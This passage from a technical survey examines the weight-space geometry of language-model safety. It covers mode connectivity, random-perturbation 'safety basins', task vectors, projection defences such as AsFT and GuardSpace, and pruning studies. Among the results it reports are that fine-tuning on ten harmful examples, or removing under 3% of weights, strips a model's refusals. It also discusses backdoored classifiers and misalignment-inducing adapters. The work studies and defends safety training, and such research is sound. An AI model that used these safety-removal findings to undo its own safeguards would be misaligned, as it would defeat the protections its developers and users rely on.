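They then used the barrier in training. Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises the loss between the new model and the old one, and also trains the network to respond similarly to images with and without boxes. In one experiment, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and they fine-tuned on 2,500 images without them. After ordinary fine-tuning, when a box was placed on a random image, the network still gave the label indicated by the box 83% of the time. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, it did so 9% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy on images without boxes was only slightly lower (74.1% against 75.7%). The barrier explains only part of the improvement, because the other part of the method directly rewards ignoring the box, but the team found that both parts were important.

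If the same is true of language models, light fine-tuning on good examples could leave an unwanted rule in place while the model passes tests similar to those examples.

### Barriers between models that behave alike

The conjecture allows for weight symmetries and would be false if it didn't. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers on a number theory problem. Each had about 500,000 weights, and they differed only in their random seeds. Each network takes 128 numbers describing an elliptic curve and predicts whether the curve's rank, a measure of how many rational points it has, is 0 or 1. Every pair of networks gave the same answer on more than 98.8% of the test curves, and all 50 gave the most attention to the prime-numbered positions in the input.

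Konda then tested 21 points on the straight line between each of the 1,225 pairs of networks, and defined the barrier as one minus the lowest accuracy at those points. The barriers ranged from 0.18 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.556. The networks at both ends were nearly perfect, but the lowest accuracy on the line between them averaged 44%. Guessing would be right about half the time, because the two ranks are about equally common.

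Konda measured these barriers by mixing the raw weights, without first matching the networks' units. A different order of units can cause a barrier by itself, as in the two-unit network, so a barrier found without matching is not evidence that the networks behave differently. A barrier that remains after matching is only suggestive, because the matching program may have missed the best alignment. The barrier that remained between Theus and colleagues' GPT-2 models after the best matching they found could come from a difference in behaviour or from an imperfect alignment. The BERT models are a better case because they share a parent, and when Juneja and colleagues ran a matching program on the units within each attention head, it left the order unchanged.

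The choice of score can also produce a barrier. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) mixed LoRA adapters from different training methods and measured the loss on the correct answer to a maths problem when the answer came directly after the question. As the mix moved toward an adapter trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the loss rose steeply past the midpoint. But the DPO model normally writes out a long solution first, so it gives a low probability to an immediate answer even when that answer is correct. The paper attributes only part of the rise to this.

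A line without a barrier also doesn't show that two models are alike, as the small network with an unused second input illustrated. The same can happen when two features compete. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in training x₁ and x₂ both always equal the correct output. Every solution with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then has zero training loss, so a straight line of such solutions joins a network that uses only the first input to one that uses only the second. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception to the pattern they found, and expect it where the competing features are about equally simple.

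### Mixing safe and unsafe language models

A more direct approach is to score the behaviour itself along the line. Zhou and Rodolà (2026) did this in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, using LoRA adapters that make a model broadly misaligned. They mixed an adapter trained on bad medical advice with either an adapter trained on risky financial advice, which causes the same broad misalignment, or a harmless adapter scaled to the same size. The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained as the weight λ of the second adapter grew. For the two misaligned adapters, 100% is the level expected if misalignment changed evenly from one to the other, while for the harmless partner it is the level of the unmixed medical adapter.

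| Model and second adapter | λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

At this spacing, the change from misaligned to aligned is gradual but faster than proportional, since 30% of a harmless adapter removes well over 30% of the misalignment. If a tester accepted up to half the original misalignment, the boundary of the safe set would lie near λ = 0.25 for Qwen and just below 0.2 for Llama.

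The boundary depends on which questions are asked. At λ = 0.4, the Qwen mixture kept 10% of its misalignment on general questions but 37% on medical ones, the subject of its bad training data. A tester who asked only general questions would accept the mixture too early. The boundary also depends on which harmless adapter is in the mixture. One adapter, trained for retrieval and used at its natural size, removed both kinds of misalignment when it made up 10% of the mixture.

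However, the models between two unsafe ones are not always unsafe. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes image classifiers with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. The researchers joined two such classifiers by a low-loss curve trained on a small number of clean images. The triggers worked nearly 100% of the time at both ends of the curve but almost never one tenth of the way in from either end, where accuracy on clean images was about the same. Training the curve on clean images may have helped to remove the backdoors, which simply mixing two adapters would not do.

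Mixtures can also lack abilities that joint training produces. Zhou and Rodolà tested adapters that help a model answer questions about another model's internal activity, using the task of uncovering a secret word. Two adapters, each trained on a different task, succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and no mixture of them exceeded 12.6%, but an adapter trained on both tasks reached 23.7%. By the same logic, finding every mixture of two models safe does not show that a model trained on both datasets would be safe.

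Mixing can also undo much of the damage that fine-tuning on harmless data does to safety. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations between doctors and patients. Its attack success rate on 520 harmful instructions rose from 0% to 30.06%. Mixing the fine-tuned model with the original lowered the rate to 0.32% and slightly raised the medical score, from 0.571 to 0.574. The team considered mixes containing 10% to 90% of the fine-tuned model, nine in all, and chose among them by task performance. If the attack success rate had changed in proportion to the mix, even 10% of the fine-tuned model would have left it at 3%. Safety and task performance traded off smoothly across the nine mixes. The benefit was smaller where fine-tuning had done less harm, as with Qwen2.5-7B. The tests used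 only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

The line from a base model to its instruct version, the one with post-training, looks quite different. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured safety on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, at every tenth of the way:

| Share of the instruct model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, safety score | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
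| Qwen-2.5-7B, safety score | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

About two thirds of Gemma's safety gain, and all of Qwen's, comes as the instruct model's share rises from 0.9 to 1. If unsafe behaviour is measured as 100 minus the safety score, the barrier is about 24 points for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. Gemma's other abilities change earlier. At a share of 0.9, plain linear mixing already gives Gemma the instruct model's score on hard maths problems and nearly all of that model's ability to follow instructions.

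This jump is not specific to safety, since Qwen's scores for maths and for following instructions also rise by about 14 points each over the last tenth. The same pattern could appear if the researchers prompted the released models differently from the mixtures. Measurements between 0.9 and 1 would help to identify the cause.

If the jump is real, then in all three studies diluting the most recent training weakened one of its effects more than proportionally: misalignment in Zhou and Rodolà's adapters, compliance with harmful requests in Farn and colleagues' medical model, and safety in the instruct models. But *AsFT* (2025) found that Llama-2-7B stayed safe when its weights moved over a wide range along its alignment direction, and lost safety quickly when they moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Safety therefore does not always drop suddenly close to the instruct model.

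## Experiments that perturb a safe model at random

A line between two models covers only one direction in weight space. To estimate how far a safe model's weights can move in other directions before it becomes unsafe, researchers add random numbers to the weights and test the resulting model. If the model still passes after most such changes, it has a wide margin in most directions. But training moves the weights in a direction determined by a loss, and the margin in that direction can be far smaller.

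### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. For each model they drew a random direction d and scaled it layer by layer. If θᵢ stands for the weights of layer i and ‖·‖ for length, the scaled direction in that layer is

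d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖.

The perturbed model has weights θ + αd̂, so at α = 0.1 each layer's weights change by a tenth of their norm. Scaling the change to each layer makes models comparable, because a layer with large weights needs a larger change to produce the same effect.

The team moved each model in 20 steps between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5. At each step they gave it 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. Any answer without one counted as a successful attack. In all four models, the attack success rate stayed at its original low level for small α, then rose sharply over a short distance. Peng and colleagues call the flat area the safety basin. In the terms of *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the basin is the part of the safe set connected to the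 aligned model. However, tests along random lines reveal only thin slices of it.

Llama 2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed much more gradually along a random line. Its algebra score peaked at α = 0.2 rather than at the original model. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety, but later work disputes this.

They also measured safety along the line from the Llama 2 base model to the chat model. They again found a flat area around the chat model, which surprised them because fine-tuning breaks safety so easily that they had expected it to drop sharply there. The Gemma and Qwen models in the previous section, by contrast, lost much of their safety within the first tenth of the way back to the base model.

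### A score for the basin

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. Let S(α) be the attack success rate in per cent and S_max = 100 its highest possible value. Then

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)] for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, counting only points where S(α) < S_max.

They average this over three random directions, after finding that more directions barely changed the result for Llama 2.

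Suppose the attack success rate at α = −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5 is 100%, 60%, 0%, 20% and 100%. The score excludes the two outer points and averages the margins of the other three (40, 100 and 80), which gives 73.3. If the outer points counted as zeros, the score would be 44.

Because VISAGE leaves out the fully broken points, it measures a basin's depth and gives little information about its width. A model that is perfectly safe up to some α and fully broken beyond it scores 100, whether that α is 0.1 or 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work, while Bach and colleagues, using the same formula, treat it as the basin's volume.

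Llama 3 scored highest, at 90.40. It has no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) of its own, so the paper used Llama 2's. Llama 2 scored 85.32 and Mistral 82.04. The paper gives two scores for Vicuna, 77.37 in its comparison of system prompts and 73.26 beside its fine-tuning results. Vicuna is last either way, but its two scores are almost as far apart as its higher score and Mistral's.

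### Breaking safety with ten examples

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna on small sets of harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna | 73.26 or 77.37 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

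Training on a mix of the 100 harmful examples and 100 safe ones gave an attack success rate of only 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. A plot of the plane through the original Llama 2 and its two fine-tuned versions shows that training on the harmful examples alone moved the model out of the basin over five passes through the data, while mixed training left it inside.

The plot illustrates the result but doesn't explain it. A fine-tuned model that passes the safety test is in the basin by definition, so the claim that training is harmless as long as it stays in the basin is true whatever the training data. A useful explanation would let us predict from the basin's shape which training runs leave it.

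VISAGE is a score meant to predict which models will lose more safety after harmful training. Of the two models compared, Llama 2 has the higher score and was safer after each amount of harmful training, but by only 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. With only two models, a meaningless score would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

In a second comparison, using Bach and colleagues' data, the model with the higher VISAGE score had the higher attack success rate after fine-tuning, the opposite of what VISAGE predicts. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen at random from a larger collection. Before training, Qwen had the higher VISAGE score (78.5 against 67.7) and the lower attack success rate (2.1% against 3.2%). After training, its attack success rate was 12.7%, compared with 9.8% for Llama. Qwen's rate was also higher when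 the team chose the examples in two other ways. The two VISAGE scores may not be fully comparable, because Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model. Still, the evidence that VISAGE predicts differences between models consists of two pairs, only one of which fits the prediction.

Within a single model, higher VISAGE scores did go with lower attack success rates. Depending on how the team chose the examples, Qwen's score after fine-tuning was 65.5, 57.0 or 48.8, and its attack success rate was 5.8%, 12.7% or 18.4%, respectively. But the team could measure these scores only after fine-tuning, so it couldn't have used them as a warning beforehand.

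### Why random directions flatter a model

A model can have a wide basin in random directions and still lose its safety after ten examples because there are so many directions. Suppose that a model has 7 billion weights and its safety depends on movement in only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions. A random step favours no direction, so on average each one receives an equal share of its squared length. The 1,000 that matter together receive

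1,000 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000014

of the squared length. Taking the square root, a random step of length 1 moves the model by only about 0.0004 in the directions that matter. Training that moved the weights only in those directions could go equally far in them with a step about 2,600 times shorter.

Peng and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to plot the path of fine-tuning. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to that path and shows little of the model's movement along it, so they used the line from the original to the final model instead.

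Random changes to a model's weights affect its behaviour. *Neural Thickets* (2026) applied 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Many of the changed models did better than the original on some reasoning tasks and worse on others, and improvements were more common among the changed versions of larger models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a possible reason for the improvements. When they replaced what a LoRA adapter adds at each weight matrix with a vector that was the same for every input, the model kept about 85% of the adapter's benefit. If the original model already has an ability and needs only a constant shift in its activations to use it, random weight changes may sometimes produce that shift.

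### How far noise and training move the weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of movement for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its average safety score stayed above 0.9 out of 1 when they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every weight. Over 7 billion weights, this noise has a length of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251. The other distances are much shorter:

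| Change to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| Official fine-tuning for long documents | 152 |
| Return to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |

The noise moved the weights about 3,500 times as far as the harmful fine-tuning did. But the noise spread over all directions, so it moved the weights only about 0.003 in any given direction. The harmful fine-tuning moved them 24 times as far as the noise did along the fine-tuning's own direction.

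The base model, which has had no safety training, is at a distance of only 26 from the instruct model. A ball of radius 251 around the instruct model therefore contains the base model, even though most random points on the ball's surface pass the test. One of the simplest ways to describe a region is as all models within a certain distance of a safe one, and that description fails here at the radius suggested by the random perturbations.

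Chen and colleagues also compared how quickly scores fall along different directions after scaling all of them to the same length. Random directions gave wide basins. They also searched for the most damaging direction, and along it the scores collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Fine-tuning directions fell between these two extremes. The direction of the official long-document version had a basin about as wide as a random one, while training on ordinary instructions gave a narrower and sharper basin. Along the AdvBench direction, safety failed quickly but maths, coding and general knowledge did not. The safety basin was also narrower in the direction of training on insecure code than in that of training on secure code, but general knowledge showed no such difference.

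More random samples would not expose these dangerous directions. Using 100,000 samples, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen's AdvBench score exactly unchanged. They state a noise level of 0.01 per weight for this test, which is hard to reconcile with their measurement that Qwen's coding score had dropped to zero at 0.006. Even if the 90% figure is right, the directions that training follows may be too rare for any random sample to include.

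Tolerance of noise does limit the damage in the worst direction, but only very close to the model. Let p be the average score of noisy copies of a model, where 1 is perfect, and σ the noise per weight. After a change of length r in any direction, noisy copies of the new model score on average at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, this guarantees a score of 0.5 at r = 0.0038 and only 0.02 at r = 0.01. The ten harmful training steps went about seven times further than that.

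Wide basins may still help against ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 models (127 million weights each), one in the usual way and one with fresh noise added to its weights at every step, then fine-tuned both to follow instructions. Loss on general text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the model trained in the usual way and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the model trained with noise, so the second kept more of its general language ability. The experiment did not test safety.

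Basins also seem to widen with model size. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 than in the 7-billion version. Among Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models, the one with 0.5 billion weights had hardly any flat area, and the basin at 32 billion was nearly twice as wide as at 7 billion. They measured noise per weight, so the larger number of directions does not by itself explain the increase. No model in these experiments has more than 32 billion weights, and the search for the worst direction covered only models with 7 or 8 billion. It is not known whether the basins of frontier models are also wider along the dangerous directions.

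### The narrow basin

*AsFT* describes the basin with two chosen directions instead of random ones. The alignment direction is the weights of a chat model minus those of its base model. The harmful direction is the change that fine-tuning on harmful examples produces. With S as the harmfulness score, the narrow safety basin consists of all pairs (α, β) with

S(θ + α·d_aligned + β·d_harm) ≤ S_threshold, |α| ≤ ε₁ and |β| ≤ ε₂,

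where ε₁ is much larger than ε₂. The measured limits, in relative units, do differ greatly:

| Largest tolerated step | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment direction | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful direction | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |
| Ratio | 13 | 44 | 67 |

These figures are the largest steps that the model tolerates on either side. The base model lies on the same line, so if it is unsafe, the basin must end before it. A model that tolerated a long step away from its base model but only a short one towards it would still count as having a wide basin. Gemma and Qwen instruct models can therefore lose safety suddenly on the way to their base models and still have basins that are wide by this measure.

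The AsFT training method tries to keep fine-tuning inside the narrow basin. It splits each weight update ΔW into a part along the alignment direction and a remainder, and adds a penalty on the remainder to the task loss:

L = L_task + λ‖remainder of ΔW‖².

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned to sort news articles, using 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests unseen in training, compared with 4.0% with AsFT, and its accuracy was 84.3% in both cases. With 20% harmful examples, unsafe answers rose to 46.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% with AsFT, which was one point less accurate. Across four models from three families, the average share of unsafe answers was 43.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.6% with AsFT.

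These results are strong, but the geometry behind them is less certain. AsFT justifies its penalty by observing that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. Random directions, many of which do no harm, were also almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.0085. In a space this large, nearly any two unrelated directions are.

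The same fact complicates AsFT's main control experiment. Penalising the remainder reduced harmful answers, but penalising the part along the alignment direction did not. If nearly the whole update belongs to the remainder, penalising it restricts almost all movement, while penalising the other part restricts almost none, so the benefit could come from moving less in general. The comparison with Lisa, an earlier method that limits how far the weights drift, is some evidence that direction matters too. Averaged over five shares of harmful data from 0% to 20%, the better of two versions of Lisa gave 14.5% unsafe answers and AsFT gave 4.1%. But Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways, so comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on the length of the whole update would be a cleaner test.

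### How the test shapes the basin

Searching for refusal phrases can misclassify a model's responses. When Peng and colleagues asked Llama 2 for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses, it refused at α = 0 and α = 0.25. At α = −0.25 it began a fluent list of guidelines, starting with identifying the needs of the people one is trying to help. An attacker would learn little from this answer, though it isn't a refusal. At α = ±0.5 the model produced strings of unconnected words, which contain no refusal phrases either and so count as successful attacks. A test for usable harmful advice would count those strings as safe. The search also counted some outputs as refusals only because the Llama 2 base model had repeated the safety language in its system prompt.

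Peng and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. They found that Llama 2's text remained fluent up to about |α| = 0.4, including at points where its attack success rate was already high, so the edge of the basin is not simply the point where the network stops working. They also scored the responses with Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, and found a similar basin shape on both AdvBench and a second set of prompts. The basin is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the keyword search, although its exact width and depth may be.

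In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual decline. They added noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored its answers to harmful requests using a classifier from the HarmBench test, Llama Guard 3, and a search for refusal phrases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Change to the weights | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
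|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Low noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Medium noise | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| High noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |

Attack success rose at every noise level by all three measures, with no flat stretch at low noise and no sudden jump, though stronger noise might still produce a jump. The measures disagreed more as the noise grew, so a tester with a limit of 20% would accept the high-noise model by one measure and reject it by the other two. They disagreed even more when the team added noise to the network's internal signals instead of its weights. At the strongest setting, the HarmBench classifier counted 23.3% of attacks as successful and Llama Guard 3 counted 62.7%.

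Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, damaged safety more than low noise did on all three measures, but hurt perplexity less. A developer who relied on a model's tolerance of noise could therefore underestimate how much a routine change affects its safety.

The choice of test may also explain why Peng and colleagues saw a basin for safety but not for ability. Chen and colleagues say this is because the ability tests were scored by the probability of the correct answer, which changes smoothly with the weights. When they instead had models write out answers and marked each one right or wrong, they also found basins for maths, coding and general knowledge. Qwen's coding score stayed between 0.88 and 0.89 with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, fell to 0.54 at 0.0045 and reached zero at 0.006. In a Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the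 one for general knowledge.

Part of the flatness comes from how models choose words. If a model always picks the most probable next word, small changes in probability have no effect until another word becomes more probable. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the scores from which the model computes these probabilities. A refusal could survive many such shifts and then fail suddenly. Chen and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, because noisy copies of Qwen each used different words to refuse a request to plan a government database hack, though their published example covers only that request.

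Changing the system prompt changes the measured basin, even though the weights stay the same. Mistral version 0.1 has a VISAGE score of 74.11 with its default prompt, 20.78 without it, and 85.66 with Llama 2's prompt, which includes an explicit instruction to answer safely. Peng and colleagues say that Llama 2's prompt improves safety in all the models, but in their own table it lowers the score of Mistral version 0.2 from 82.04 to 73.69. This puts version 0.2 below Vicuna, which it beats when both use their default prompts. A VISAGE score therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, so a company that lets customers write their own system prompts can't rely on a single score.

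For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the basin can be inverted, with the original model less safe than some of its neighbours. In a very small test, Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks that others had optimised against Llama 2. Four worked on the original model, but fewer worked on slightly perturbed copies. Adding noise to the weights before each answer might block such attacks. But as Peng and colleagues point out, an attacker could optimise prompts against the original and several noisy copies at once.

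## Experiments that add, subtract and project weight changes

Random noise barely moves a model in the directions that affect its safety, but fine-tuning can move it far in those directions. Researchers can save the weight change from one fine-tuning run and apply it again, in full, in part or in reverse. If safety had its own directions in weight space, a developer could use this method to add safety to a model, or prevent later training from moving the model along those directions, without affecting its other abilities. The evidence suggests that safety shares most of its directions with everything else a model learns, although some defences that seem to depend on safety having separate directions work fairly well.

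### Task vectors

A task vector τ is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus those of the model it started from. Adding it to the weights θ of a model with the same design gives

θ_new = θ + λτ,

where λ sets the strength. A positive λ adds the trained behaviour and a negative one subtracts it.

Suppose a network has two weights, (1, 2). Fine-tuning on toxic comments moves them to (1.6, 2.2), so the toxic task vector is (0.6, 0.2). Fine-tuning the original network on maths moves them to (1, 2.5), so the maths vector is (0, 0.5). Subtracting the toxic vector from the original weights gives (0.4, 1.8), and subtracting half of it gives (0.7, 1.9). Adding the maths vector to the original weights and subtracting the toxic one gives (0.4, 2.3), a combination that neither training run reached.

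Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this method. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and scored 1,000 texts that the edited model wrote. They compared this with several other changes:

| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity on ordinary text |
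|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtracting the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Training to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10^10 |
| Adding a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the weight change matters, not just its size. The model that produced no toxic texts had lost the ability to write, which again shows why a safety score needs to be paired with a capability score. The experiment shows that subtraction can make toxic wording rarer, but not that it can add or remove refusals, because GPT-2 Large had no safety training.

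Task vectors can also be combined. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for two image classification tasks to one model, the model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. When they added the vectors for all eight of their tasks, it kept 91.2%.

### When the arithmetic works

Adding vectors works perfectly if each one changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. Researchers call this weight disentanglement. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, studied it by assuming that outputs change in proportion to small weight changes. Under that assumption, the vector τ_B of task B leaves task A alone if

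τ_B · ∇f(x) = 0 for every input x from task A,

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output f(x) changes with each weight.

If the two-weight network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its ∇f(x) is the input (x₁, x₂). If every maths question has the input (0, 1), subtracting the toxic vector (0.6, 0.2) lowers every maths answer by 0.2. Subtracting a toxic vector of (0.6, 0) would not change the answers.

The team proved that the condition holds when two tasks rely on separate internal features, but acknowledged that real tasks often share features. They noted that the columns of the weight matrices in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, are nearly perpendicular, and took this as a sign that training encourages separation. This is weak evidence, because unrelated columns with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular anyway.

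The arithmetic also works only near the pre-trained weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP's task vectors interfere little with each other only in a small region around those weights. Simplified versions of the model, whose outputs change in exact proportion to weight changes, show less interference but perform worse overall.

A toxic task vector also contains much that has nothing to do with toxicity. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) splits such a vector into a part it shares with other task vectors and a part unique to it, and subtracts only the unique part. Accuracy on unrelated tasks fell more slowly when the researchers used more vectors to identify the shared part. One can likewise ask how much of the weight change that makes a model safe is specific to safety.

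### A small set of safety weights

The most optimistic answer came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusals but not for ordinary requests. Their score for a weight w is the average of

|w · ∂L/∂w|

over a set of examples. It estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight were zero. They computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then selected weights that ranked high for refusals, left out any that also ranked high for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

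Removing fewer than 3% of the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, both for plain requests and for two kinds of attack. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests was 0.58 before the removal and stayed above 0.5 afterward. Guessing would score about 0.375 on those tests, so a model that fell to 0.5 would have lost almost two fifths of its lead over guessing.

A second method, which gave a cleaner result, treats each weight matrix as a sum of up to 4,096 simple matrices, called ranks. The team removed the six ranks most important for refusals, except for whatever they shared with the 96 most important for ordinary instructions. Attack success rose to 71% for plain requests and above 90% for both attacks, while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

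The team had to exclude the weights needed for ordinary requests from the set it removed. When it removed all the weights that scored highest for refusals, the model became unsafe, but its accuracy also fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. The weights that contribute most to refusals are therefore also among those the model needs to handle language at all.

The list of safety weights also depends on the prompts used to find it. Li and colleagues tested methods including Wei and colleagues' score on ten collections of harmful prompts, and the ten lists the score produced only partly agreed. But ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so the score isn't picking weights at random.

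If these weights hold the model's safety, freezing them during fine-tuning should preserve it. Wei and colleagues froze the highest-scoring safety weights while fine-tuning the model on harmless instructions. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
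| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. So some weights may be necessary for refusals in the current model, but freezing them is not enough to keep the model safe.

### Defences that project updates

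A projection defence removes the part of each weight update that points in certain directions, rather than freezing individual weights. These defences differ in how they choose the directions.

Safe LoRA, one of the best-known projection methods, uses the difference between the weights of a chat model and its base model to define alignment directions. After fine-tuning, it compares each layer's update with these directions, and if the update differs too much from them, it keeps only the part that lies along them.

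GuardSpace, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, starts from harmful prompts instead. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let the columns of X be the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads a set of harmful prompts. An update ΔW leaves the layer's response to them unchanged if

ΔW X = 0.

To enforce this, the program builds a matrix P that keeps only the directions in which the harmful inputs have no component. It then replaces ΔW with ΔW P.

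In the two-weight network, suppose all known harmful prompts have the input (1, 0), and fine-tuning would change the weights by (0.3, 0.5). The projection reduces this change to (0, 0.5), so the answers to those prompts stay the same. On an ordinary input of (0.6, 0.8), the output rises by 0.40 instead of 0.58, so the model learns less. On a new harmful prompt with the input (0.8, 0.6), the output still changes by 0.30.

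If every layer meets the condition exactly, the whole network's response to the recorded inputs stays the same. The first layer's outputs don't change, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on. The permitted updates form a region in a strong sense, because the region is connected, a few matrices describe it, and checking whether a model belongs to it takes only a multiplication. But the guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. If those are the prompts alone, it covers only the first word of the answer, since each further word gives the layers a new input.

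In practice, the method seems to generalise well beyond the recorded prompts. The GuardSpace team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, with 10% harmful examples in the training data, and tested it on harmful prompts it had not seen. These are the averages over the three tasks:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4% | 35.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 40.5% | 67.5% |
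| Safe LoRA | 17.6% | 64.7% |
| AsFT | 8.1% | 67.9% |
| GuardSpace | 2.4% | 69.8% |

GuardSpace also starts its adapter from the parts of the weights that matter least for harmful prompts, but most of the safety benefit comes from the projection. On the maths task, unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 52.0% without the projection, but only to 5.2% without the special starting point. The share of unsafe answers also depended on the number of prompts, falling from 24.8% with 120 prompts to between 4% and 6% with more than about 220.

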